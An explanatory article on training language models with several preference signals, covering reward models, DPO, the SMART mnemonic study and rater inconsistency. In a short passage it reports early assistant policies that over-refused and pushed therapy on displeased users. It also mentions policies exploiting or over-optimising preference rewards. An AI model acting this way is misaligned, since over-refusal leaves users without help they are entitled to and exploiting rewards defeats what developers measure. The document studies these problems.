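# Training language models on several user preferences at once: simplicity, imageability and other signals

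## What it means to train a model on several preferences

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to produce outputs that people judge to be better. These judgements rarely concern only one quality. A student comparing two memory aids for a hard word may find one easier to follow and the other easier to picture, and may then learn faster from the one she liked less. Each quality that people judge is a preference dimension. Examples include simplicity, imageability (how readily a text evokes a mental picture), helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on several preferences means collecting judgements on more than one dimension and using them all to train a single model, even though they often conflict.

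Raters are the people who supply the judgements. Some compare or score outputs, while others use the outputs and developers record their behaviour. For example, a student is a rater if her flashcard app counts her wrong answers.

### From pairs of outputs to a trained model

In pretraining, developers train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but answers questions badly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models continue the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training,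 names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

Those later stages usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Preference data therefore mostly consist of pairs of outputs for the same prompt $x$: $y_w$, which a rater preferred, and $y_l$, which the rater rejected.

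A list of wins and losses does not yet tell a developer how good a new output is. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden quality score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

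Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time. An output whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all outputs for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward of 2 means nothing by itself, and comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards.

Developers estimate the rewards by training a reward model, commonly a copy of the language model with its final layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training makes the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs. The reward model can then score outputs that no rater has seen.

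The last step changes the language model itself. Researchers call the model at this point the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, because they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and reward, looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

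The left-hand term is the average reward, and the right-hand term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without some such constraint, the policy can produce outputs unlike any that the reward model learned from, where high scores no longer reflect human judgement, or it can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

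In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic split their comparisons into halves, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of the two. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for optimization gave steadily higher scores than the other. Their drift penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, and they suspected that they could have done without it, so the penalty is one safeguard among several and its best size is a practical matter.

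Reinforcement learning is costly and can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. For any reward, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective has an exact form: the starting model's probability for each output, multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

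$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It is hopelessly expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible output, but it is the same for all outputs to one prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimize directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model:

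$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Before training, the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the other, the loss on that pair falls only to about 0.626. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move far from the starting model before the loss flattens out. Each update raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the other, and it gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's output could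 degenerate.

Liu and colleagues judge a separate reward model the better choice when comparisons are scarce or the Bradley–Terry assumption fits poorly. They consider DPO most attractive when the policy is flexible enough to express the raters' preferences. Both methods have a more basic limitation for training on several dimensions, because a standard reward model gives each output one score and a DPO pair has one winner. Neither can record that one output is simpler than another but harder to picture.

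Preference tuning is now one stage among several. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. They still use human preferences mainly for things no program can check, such as how good a piece of creative writing is. The order of the stages varies. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the training pipelines of the open models Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, which run supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then training on checkable tasks. In *Rufus-Air*, an eight-stage recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) leave preference tuning until last because they consider a preference reward for open-ended writing the one a policy is most likely to exploit. Their final stage raised the model's win rate on a set of creative-writing prompts from 38.6%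 to 53.0%.

### Keyword mnemonics and SMART

Memory aids for vocabulary make a good test case, because people can judge them on several dimensions and measure whether they work. A keyword mnemonic links a hard word to a simpler word that sounds like it and explains the link. For "benevolent", the keyword might be "benefit", which sounds similar. A boss who gives employees benefits is kind, which is what "benevolent" means.

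The keyword method is much older than language models. Atkinson and Raugh (1975), in *An Application of the Mnemonic Keyword Method*, taught 120 Russian nouns to 52 Stanford undergraduates over three days. All the students heard each word and saw its English translation. Half also saw an English keyword and were told to picture it together with the translation. The Russian for "bell", *zvonok*, contains a sound like "oak", so a student could imagine an oak tree with little brass bells for acorns. Tested on the whole list a day after the last lesson, the keyword group got 72% right and the others 46%. *WordCraft* (2026), a paper on helping language learners with models that handle text and images, still divides the method into the same two steps, finding a similar-sounding keyword and then forming a vivid mental image.

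In the mnemonic case, simplicity means that the keyword is simpler than the word to be learned. "Benefit" meets this standard as a keyword for "benevolent". A keyword that the student has to look up would give her a second hard word to learn. Simplicity applies only to the keyword, so a mnemonic can have a simple keyword and still have a long, convoluted explanation.

Psychologists have measured imageability, a property of words or whole sentences, since the 1960s. Under the original instructions, reproduced in *Measuring inconsistencies can lead you forward* (Dellantonio, Mulatti and colleagues, 2014), raters judged how quickly and easily a noun aroused a mental image, with "apple" as a high example and "fact" as a low one. In *It's All in the Interaction*, a study of the words that children learn early, raters using a seven-point scale gave nouns an average of 6.3 and grammatical words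 2.0.

The original instructions for rating imageability counted a sound "or other sensory experience" as an image, and Dellantonio and colleagues argue that raters therefore counted bodily feelings too. That would explain why words for emotions score high on imageability but low on concreteness, even though the two measures are usually closely correlated.

The relevant imageability for a mnemonic is that of its explanation, which can differ from that of the word being taught. In the Russian experiment, students without keywords recalled 55% of the words whose translations were easiest to picture and 38% of those whose translations were hardest to picture. With keywords, recall was 75% and 72%. A scene built around a keyword can apparently make up for a meaning that is hard to picture.

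SMART is a language model that writes keyword mnemonics for difficult English words in a graduate admissions exam. In *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"*, Balepur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the open model LLaMA-2 70B on mnemonics from a public website, then showed its outputs to students in a flashcard app. The team collected students' votes between two mnemonics, their ratings of single mnemonics, and the number of attempts they needed to learn a word. A Bayesian model combined these signals into one estimate of each mnemonic's effectiveness, and the mnemonic with the higher estimate in each pair became the winner for DPO. Two researchers who study mnemonics then scored the finished model's outputs on simplicity and imageability, which had not been training signals. A human writer did much better on both, so Balepur and colleagues proposed that developers could collect feedback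 on these qualities and train on it.

### Two kinds of conflict

Two dimensions of preference, such as simplicity and imageability, can conflict even for a single rater. For example, one mnemonic might have an everyday keyword but an explanation that brings no image to mind, while another describes a striking scene but uses a keyword that half the class doesn't know. A student can see the merits of both and still be unable to say which is better.

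Raters can also disagree about the same dimension. In *Vampires and nurses are rated differently by younger and older adults*, Grandy, Lindenberger and Schmiedek (2020) had two age groups in Berlin rate the imageability of 2,592 German nouns from 0 to 100. The two groups agreed closely across the whole list, with a correlation of 0.94, but differed widely on particular words. People in their twenties gave the word for "son" an average of 46, while people over seventy gave it 88. For "fairy", the younger group averaged 77 and the older group 57. On words like these, an average over everyone would represent neither group well. The midpoint for "son" is 67, about twenty points from each group's average.

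Conflicts between raters and conflicts between dimensions call for different treatment. When raters differ, it helps to know who they are, and more ratings from each group make the difference easier to estimate. More ratings don't settle a conflict between dimensions, because even if a thousand students agreed that one mnemonic is simpler and the other more vivid, the developer would still have to decide which one the model should learn to write.

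A plain vote hides the distinction. If a hundred students compare the two mnemonics and split 50 to 50, they may all find the two equally good, half may care mainly about simplicity and half about vividness, or they may not have been paying attention. The Bradley–Terry formula assigns the two mnemonics equal rewards in all three cases, because in its standard form it assumes that all raters share one scale of quality. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring real differences between raters can bias the reward estimates and leave the policy poorly matched to the people it is meant to serve.

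Scoring each dimension separately shows where they conflict. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are invented for three imaginary mnemonics for the same word.

| Mnemonic | Simplicity | Imageability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Mnemonic A is simpler than C, which is simpler than B, but the order is reversed for imageability. A scores 0.9 on simplicity and 0.2 on imageability, while C scores 0.6 and 0.5. No mnemonic in the table is better than another on both dimensions.

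An output is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. A, B and C are Pareto-optimal within this set and form its Pareto front. A fourth mnemonic with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 would not join them, since C is both simpler and more vivid. The same definition applies to policies, using each policy's average scores over many prompts. Pareto optimality does not rank A against B, so a developer who wants a ranking has to decide how much each dimension counts.

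### Helpfulness and harmlessness, the early case

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early large experiment on training assistants with two preferences, collecting separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, raters asked a model for help with a task and chose the more helpful of two replies. For harmlessness, raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers then treated as the rejected one. The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

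A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, or only on harmlessness comparisons, did worse than chance on the other set. For example, a model that rewards full and willing answers will tend to pick the wrong reply when the request is for help with a bank robbery. Training on both sets largely fixed this, and larger reward models handled the mixture better. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5% in their largest, with 52 billion. Part of the trade-off was therefore a limit of small models. Preferences also don't always conflict. Adding comparisons of summaries to the mixture did not reduce the large reward models' accuracy on helpfulness, harmlessness or summaries.

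Early in the project, many of the policies responded to any sign of displeasure from the user by advising therapy. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had emphasized harmlessness too much relative to helpfulness, and they partly corrected this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also blamed their instructions to raters, who had picked the worse reply in each hostile exchange. Refusing is easy to learn, and the resulting data contained many examples of what to avoid but almost no thoughtful answers to harmful requests. They recommended that later work ask raters to pick the best reply instead.

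## What raters are asked and what their answers measure

The way developers ask for judgements affects what a model can learn from them, as Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons showed. Scores and votes are expressed preferences, because they record what a rater says is better. Measured results, such as the number of attempts a student needs to learn a word, are observed preferences, because they show what worked better for the user. SMART's developers collected both kinds from the same group of students.

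### Three signals from one flashcard app

To create pairs for students to compare, the team had the fine-tuned model write five mnemonics for each of 1,000 words from the admissions exam. The team kept the two that best combined high probability under the model with little shared wording. High probability made the pair typical of the model's output, and different wording gave students a real choice, which should reduce ties.

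In the app, a student sees a word and types its definition. The program checks her answer, and she can override the result. A session covers 5 to 50 new words and lasts until she has defined them all correctly.

If a learner gets a word wrong, the app shows her only one mnemonic from the pair, so the other cannot influence her rating, and asks her to rate it from 1 to 5. The card then goes back into the pile. If she gets the word right, the app shows both mnemonics in random order and asks which would help her learn best, with the option of calling them equal. The app also counts how many attempts she needs to get each word right, which takes no extra work from her.

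Each signal gives a way to choose between two mnemonics: pick the one with more votes, the one with the higher average rating, or the one whose students needed fewer attempts on average. But a student who knew the word at first sight votes on mnemonics she never needed, so she is guessing which would have helped. And because different students studied with each mnemonic, one can look more effective because it happened to go to quicker learners.

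The team recruited 47 students through exam-preparation forums, advertisements and university courses, and paid them $50 each. To check attention, some votes included a clearly bad mnemonic, and the team discarded the data of two students who chose it. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* reports 2,684 preferences from the other 45 students over three months: 1,693 votes, 389 ratings and 602 learning records. The votes covered 460 pairs of mnemonics, the learning records 170 and the ratings 121. Pairs with learning records had an average of 3.5 each, or fewer than two students per mnemonic.

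### How far the signals agree

The team then checked how often two signals gave the same winner, leaving out ties. The intervals in the table are calculated from the counts and give the range of true agreement rates reasonably compatible with them.

| Signals compared | Pairs | Same winner | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and ratings | 80 | 54 | 0.675 | 0.57 to 0.77 |
| Ratings and learning | 73 | 37 | 0.507 | 0.40 to 0.62 |
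| Votes and learning | 59 | 24 | 0.407 | 0.29 to 0.53 |

*A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* concludes that expressed and observed preferences disagree, but its figures show only that their agreement is not clearly different from chance. Two unrelated signals would agree about half the time, and both of the intervals for learning include 0.5. Even for the result of 24 out of 59, a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. If students systematically preferred the worse mnemonics, agreement would fall well below half, but these samples are too small to show that.

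Noise also pulls agreement towards 50%. Suppose one mnemonic in each pair is better, and votes and learning records each identify it 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will agree on only 58% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), even though both measure the same thing. With fewer than two students per mnemonic, the learning records may well be less than 70% accurate.

The table shows that votes match ratings more often than they match learning, and the gap of 27 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance. The students' votes and ratings have something in common that did not show up in their attempts.

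The team also compared individual students' ratings with the number of attempts they took to learn each word. If students could tell which mnemonics worked for them, higher ratings would go with fewer attempts, but the correlation was only −0.06. This figure could hide a modest relationship because it pools words of different difficulty, and hard words take more attempts however good the mnemonic is. Attempts within a session also don't measure whether the student still knows the word a month later.

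### Scores, votes and second answers

Votes and ratings are both opinions about the same mnemonics, yet they produced different winners in a third of the pairs. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had found much the same with answers to general instructions. Their raters scored single answers from 1 to 7 and also compared answers in pairs. The researchers checked whether the higher-scoring answer also won the comparison. Scores and comparisons gave the same result for only 41% of 500 pairs. In most of the mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Where both produced a winner, they agreed about 66% of the time, almost exactly as in SMART.

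Raters seem to notice different things when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. In one case, raters comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Raters scoring the same answers separately marked the dense one down heavily for its density and for not following the instructions.

Whether people score answers or compare them also affects how good a model appears to be. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using feedback from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had each pick the best of 64 answers. They then measured the win rate of those picks against a reference model's answers. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained picks improved on the base model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained picks by 5.3. When people scored each answer separately, the gains were nearly equal,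 at 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively.

Comparing items may work better than scoring them when the quality being judged is vague. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings on five dimensions, and on every dimension they agreed with one another more when they compared pairs than when they scored each painting. The gain in agreement was largest for overall quality and smallest for colouring, which fits the idea that comparison helps most where the criteria are loosest.

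Methods disagree partly because people are inconsistent with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with a rate of 74% when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. SMART's 67.5% agreement between votes and ratings is therefore about what a researcher might get by asking one person the same question twice. This comparison is rough because SMART's winners pool several students' answers and exclude ties, both of which should make them more consistent than one person's answer.

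People's answers are least stable when considerations conflict. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They did so least when seven of the patients' eight features favoured the same person, and more often when the features were evenly split. If the same holds for vocabulary mnemonics, votes will be least reliable on pairs where one mnemonic is simpler and the other more vivid.

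### Plans that people choose and plans that work

SMART's learning data were too limited to establish whether people can recognize what helps them. A larger experiment on step-by-step plans, reported in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), provides better evidence. The researchers built a website, Planorama, where 126 people worked on 300 questions, half of them mathematical word problems and half trivia questions that required several facts. Language models had written two plans for each question, 600 in all.

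Most users first saw both plans and voted for the one they expected to help more, or called a tie. The site then gave them one of the two at random, regardless of their vote. The plan appeared one step at a time beside a calculator or a search tool, and users had three minutes to answer. The site logged whether their first answer was right and how long it took. It recorded 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 executions (attempts to answer a question by following a plan). To decide which plan was more helpful, Balepur and colleagues combined accuracy and time in a statistical model that, unlike SMART's comparison of attempts, allows for differences in users' skill.

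The plan users voted for was the more helpful one for 52% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the trivia questions, counting a tie as half. Allowing for chance, the combined result is consistent with a true rate of about 48% to 60%, so these data could fit a weak relationship between votes and helpfulness, but not a strong one. Each plan had only eight or nine executions on average, so some of the plans labelled more helpful probably weren't, and even a perfect judge would have scored below 100%.

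A second test doesn't depend on deciding which plan in each pair was better. Since the site assigned plans at random, many users had to follow the plan they had voted against. They were about as accurate and fast as users who got the plan they wanted. This result also counts against the idea that users know what suits them personally and just differ from one another.

Users preferred plans with fewer steps and, for trivia, plans that repeated more words from the question. Together with sentence length, variety of vocabulary and readability, these features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in votes, but at most about 5% of the variation in helpfulness. Shorter plans did help with trivia, so the preference for fewer steps was not always misleading.

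One question was how many three-pointers a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-point baskets in each. One plan was to calculate totals for all 15 games before dividing. The other was to find her points per game (23), subtract the 14 from free throws and two-pointers, and divide the remaining 9 by 3. Most users voted for the first plan, although its accuracy was 30%, compared with 100% for the second.

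Other flaws in a plan appear only when someone follows it. One plan for a trivia question combined two lookups in a single search. This looked efficient, but the search tool sent a user to an irrelevant page. The alternative plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it answered correctly. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed executions of the least helpful plans and found that most of the failures came from correct steps carried out badly. For example, a user told to multiply a price by the number of letters in "Jessica" counted six letters instead of seven. A rater who only reads the plan is unlikely to foresee such a mistake.

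Models were little better than users at predicting which plan was more helpful. GPT-4o picked the more helpful plan for 59% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the trivia questions. Six reward models had accuracies from 51% to 60%. Most of them were better at predicting which plan users would vote for than which plan would help more.

An earlier study, *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found a similar weakness in programmers' judgements. It gave 243 programmers 35 minutes of coding tasks, with an AI assistant for all but a control group, and recorded how often they accepted the assistant's suggestions or copied its code. These rates were correlated with how helpful the programmers thought the assistant was, but not with how well they performed. Accepting a suggestion is behaviour that an app can log as easily as SMART's app logged attempts, but it is still a judgement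 made before the user knows the outcome. An observed preference has to be based on a result, such as a finished task or a learned word.

Liking and results can also go together. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 adults to set up equations and varied the feedback after each attempt. One group saw only the correct answer, a second also read an explanation, and a third also read an explanation that covered their own error. A fourth group worked towards the answer with a chatbot that asked guiding questions. The last three groups rated their feedback as more effective than the first group did, but neither kind of explanation reliably improved learning.

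Chatbot users found the session more interesting and less frustrating than people given explanations did, although it took nearly twice as long. They also scored 9 percentage points higher on questions like those they had practised. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the chatbot would require more effort for no gain. The learning advantage only just reached statistical significance and did not extend to other kinds of question, so the study needs repeating. Still, a method's popularity should not be taken as a sign that it doesn't work.

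### When an answer is not a preference

All these comparisons assume that a vote or score at least reflects what the rater prefers, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it often doesn't. Decades of survey research have found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and construct preferences on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that an answer reflects a stable preference when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, already have views that persist over time, and are asked in a way that doesn't distort those views. They accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse output meet these conditions. They are mainly concerned about judgements involving values, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

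Some raters were very inconsistent. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. On a harm scale from 0 to 100, another person gave 100 to one request for ways around a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a second such request. Most differences were smaller. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time, though these figures come from only three pairs of prompts.

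Averaging many ratings removes such errors when raters err equally in both directions, but the less consistent raters gave lower harm scores overall. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

They also respond to the suggestion that a richer statistical model could account for the inconsistency, arguing that its causes call for different remedies. A developer should discard or discount an answer with no preference behind it, but should improve the question if the answer depends on the wording. Asking twice helps to find both problems, but it cannot reveal that raters understand the question differently. For example, one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally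 supportive. Narrower dimensions should reduce this risk, because raters have less room to differ over whether "benefit" is a simpler word than "benevolent" than over whether a mnemonic would help someone learn.

Developers could instead ask people directly which qualities they value, but their answers are hard to connect with particular outputs. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who first said how much seven qualities of AI responses, including factuality and creativity, mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 responses. The survey had not asked about length, formatting or the language of refusals, but these were at least as closely related to the ratings as automatic measures of the seven qualities.

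People who said they valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that other people perceived as strong in it. They did not give higher ratings to responses that scored well on the automatic measure of that quality, so the measures may have missed what people meant by it. Concrete requests were easier to match with behaviour. For example, people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. But people can be wrong about what drives their choices. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that users believed urgency decided whether they wanted AI to draft an email, while their choices depended more on how much effort the email would take.

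### What results leave out

Even if opinions are an uncertain guide, training on results alone could reward mnemonics that people object to. One mnemonic that SMART's students saw linked "obtuse" to "abuse", explaining that a person who is abused may not understand the situation, just as an obtuse person is slow to understand. One annotator objected that this could seem to call people who had suffered abuse slow. The mnemonic got the lowest possible rating, 1, and no votes, but the student who studied with it learned the word in one attempt.

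One student's quick success is hardly evidence that the mnemonic works, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A count of attempts contains no information about offence, so the ratings and votes exposed a problem that no quantity of learning records would have. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* gives this as a reason for using both expressed and observed preferences. The paper predicts worse results from training on other easily logged behaviour. A news model trained on clicks could spread misinformation, and a model trained on the time people spend looking at advertisements could produce addictive content.

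What people like also matters in its own right. Balepur and colleagues warn that training only on what helps users would be paternalistic, an "eat your veggies" approach, and suggest that developers can still adjust helpful outputs to users' tastes. A student who dislikes her mnemonics may stop using the app, and then she won't learn anything from them.

Results are also expensive to measure. The Planorama study cost $4,000 for 300 questions, all of which had answers that a program could check. For creative writing or personal advice, it is often unclear what result to measure. SMART's attempt counts were free, but they covered far fewer pairs than votes did, because students studied with a mnemonic only after getting a word wrong. Balepur and colleagues propose measuring results only for selected cases. For the rest, they suggest asking experts or teaching users to look past superficial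 features.

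## Merging several kinds of feedback into one score

DPO needs one winner and one loser for each prompt, but the votes, ratings and attempt counts from SMART's students often pointed to different winners, and many pairs lacked one or two of these signals. The developers assumed that each mnemonic has a hidden quality, its latent effectiveness, which influences all three signals. They used a Bayesian model to estimate that quality from whatever feedback the mnemonic had, rather than training on votes alone and discarding every pair without a clear majority.

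### A small Bayesian model for upvotes

A Bayesian model starts from a prior, which states how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is before any data arrive, and revises it as data come in. The SMART team had already used a simple one to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning. As *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* describes, they collected 13,955 mnemonics from a website whose visitors vote each mnemonic up or down. A plain percentage would rank a mnemonic with three upvotes and no downvotes above one with 80 upvotes and 20 downvotes. The team instead treated a mnemonic's quality $q$ as the chance that a vote on it is an upvote:

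$$q \sim \text{Beta}(2, 8), \qquad \text{upvotes} \sim \text{Binomial}(\text{upvotes} + \text{downvotes},\ q)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means "follows the distribution". The team chose the prior, Beta(2, 8), which has an average of 0.2, because a quick check by hand suggested that about a fifth of the mnemonics were good. The prior has the same effect as ten earlier votes, two of them up. The estimate is therefore (2 + 3) / (10 + 3), or 0.38, for the first mnemonic and (2 + 80) / (10 + 100), or 0.75, for the second. The team took the 1,000 mnemonics with the highest estimates, removed 111 as offensive or too specific to one culture, and used the remaining 889 for fine-tuning.

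### From effectiveness to feedback

The model for the students' feedback works on the same principle. Each mnemonic has an effectiveness $\theta$ between 0 and 1, with a Beta(1, 1) prior, which makes every value equally plausible. A separate formula gives the probability of each kind of feedback for a given $\theta$. Each starts with $\sigma(a\theta + b)$, where $a$ is a slope, $b$ is an intercept, and $\sigma$ is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. All mnemonics share the same slopes and intercepts, which have normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

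For votes, this step gives each mnemonic in a pair a strength $s$. A further number $\tau$, also between 0 and 1 and shared by all pairs, allows for ties:

$$s_A = \sigma(a_{\text{vote}}\,\theta_A + b_{\text{vote}}), \qquad s_B = \sigma(a_{\text{vote}}\,\theta_B + b_{\text{vote}})$$

$$P(A) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B + \tau}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{s_B}{s_A + s_B + \tau}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\tau}{s_A + s_B + \tau}$$

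The numbers of votes for A, votes for B and ties follow a multinomial distribution, as if each vote were the roll of a weighted three-sided die. Suppose A has an effectiveness of 0.7 and B of 0.4, the slope is 2, the intercept is −1 and $\tau$ is 0.3. The strengths are then 0.60 and 0.45, and the expected vote shares are about 44% for A, 33% for B and 22% for ties.

The SMART team got this formula by simplifying an extension of Bradley–Terry that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives Davidson's version, which uses $2\nu\sqrt{s_A s_B}$ in place of $\tau$, where $\nu$ controls how common ties are. With this term, ties become rarer as the two strengths move apart.

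With SMART's constant, the predicted chance of a tie depends only on the sum of the two strengths. If $\tau$ is 0.3, strengths of 0.5 and 0.5 give 23% ties, and so do strengths of 0.9 and 0.1. Davidson's formula with $\nu$ at 0.3 gives 23% for the first pair and 15% for the second. SMART's version also predicts many ties between two weak mnemonics, for example 43% when both strengths are 0.2. If higher effectiveness makes a mnemonic stronger, a tie therefore lowers the estimated effectiveness of both, even if the student liked them both. A tie doesn't favour either mnemonic, so it affects the level of the scores more than the choice of winner.

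For ratings, the model uses five slopes and five intercepts:

$$p_k = \sigma(a_k\,\theta + b_k) \ \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, 5, \qquad (r_1, \dots, r_5) \sim \text{Multinomial}\Big(\sum_k r_k,\ p\Big)$$

Here $r_k$ is the number of ratings of $k$ or lower. Multinomial probabilities must sum to one, so the five values of $p_k$ also need rescaling, which the formula leaves implicit. Because the counts are cumulative, low ratings can influence the estimate more than high ones. A rating of 1 adds one to all five counts, while a rating of 5 adds one only to $r_5$. Ratings of 2, 4 and 5 give counts of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, which the formula treats as seven observations, four of them from the rating of 2.

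The attempts a student needs follow a geometric distribution, which describes how many tries it takes to succeed when every try has the same chance $p$:

$$p = \sigma(a_{\text{learn}}\,\theta + b_{\text{learn}}), \qquad P(t \text{ attempts}) = p\,(1 - p)^{t-1}$$

If a student has the same chance $p$ of succeeding on each attempt, the average number of attempts is $1/p$. With a slope of 2 and an intercept of −0.5, $p$ is 0.71 for A and 0.57 for B, so students need about 1.4 attempts with A and 1.7 with B. Holding $p$ constant is a simplification, because practice should make a student more likely to succeed on her third attempt than on her first.

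### From feedback back to effectiveness

These formulas predict feedback from effectiveness, but the developers knew the feedback and wanted to infer the effectiveness. Bayes's rule allows this inference. The probability of any set of values given the data, called the posterior, is proportional to the prior probability of those values multiplied by the probability of the data given those values.

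With 472 pairs, the posterior covers more than 900 unknowns, far too many to work out directly, so a computer draws samples from it. The computer starts with a guess for every unknown and moves step by step to other sets of values, spending most of its time among the most probable ones. After discarding the early steps, the developers can average the remaining values to estimate each mnemonic's effectiveness. SMART's developers used the No-U-Turn Sampler, which follows the shape of the posterior to make long moves and ends each move when the path starts to double back.

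The team ran the sampler five times and averaged the results. The runs settled on similar values, with an r-hat below 1.01. R-hat compares the variation between runs with the variation within them, and its ideal value is 1. Agreement between runs on which mnemonic won was above 0.75, where 1 is perfect, so the winner of some close pairs may have depended on the run.

In an invented example of how the model breaks a tie, two students vote for A, two vote for B and one calls them equal. The two students who studied with A needed one attempt each, while the two who studied with B needed two and three attempts. The example uses the slopes and intercepts above and assumes that either A's effectiveness is 0.7 and B's is 0.4, or the reverse.

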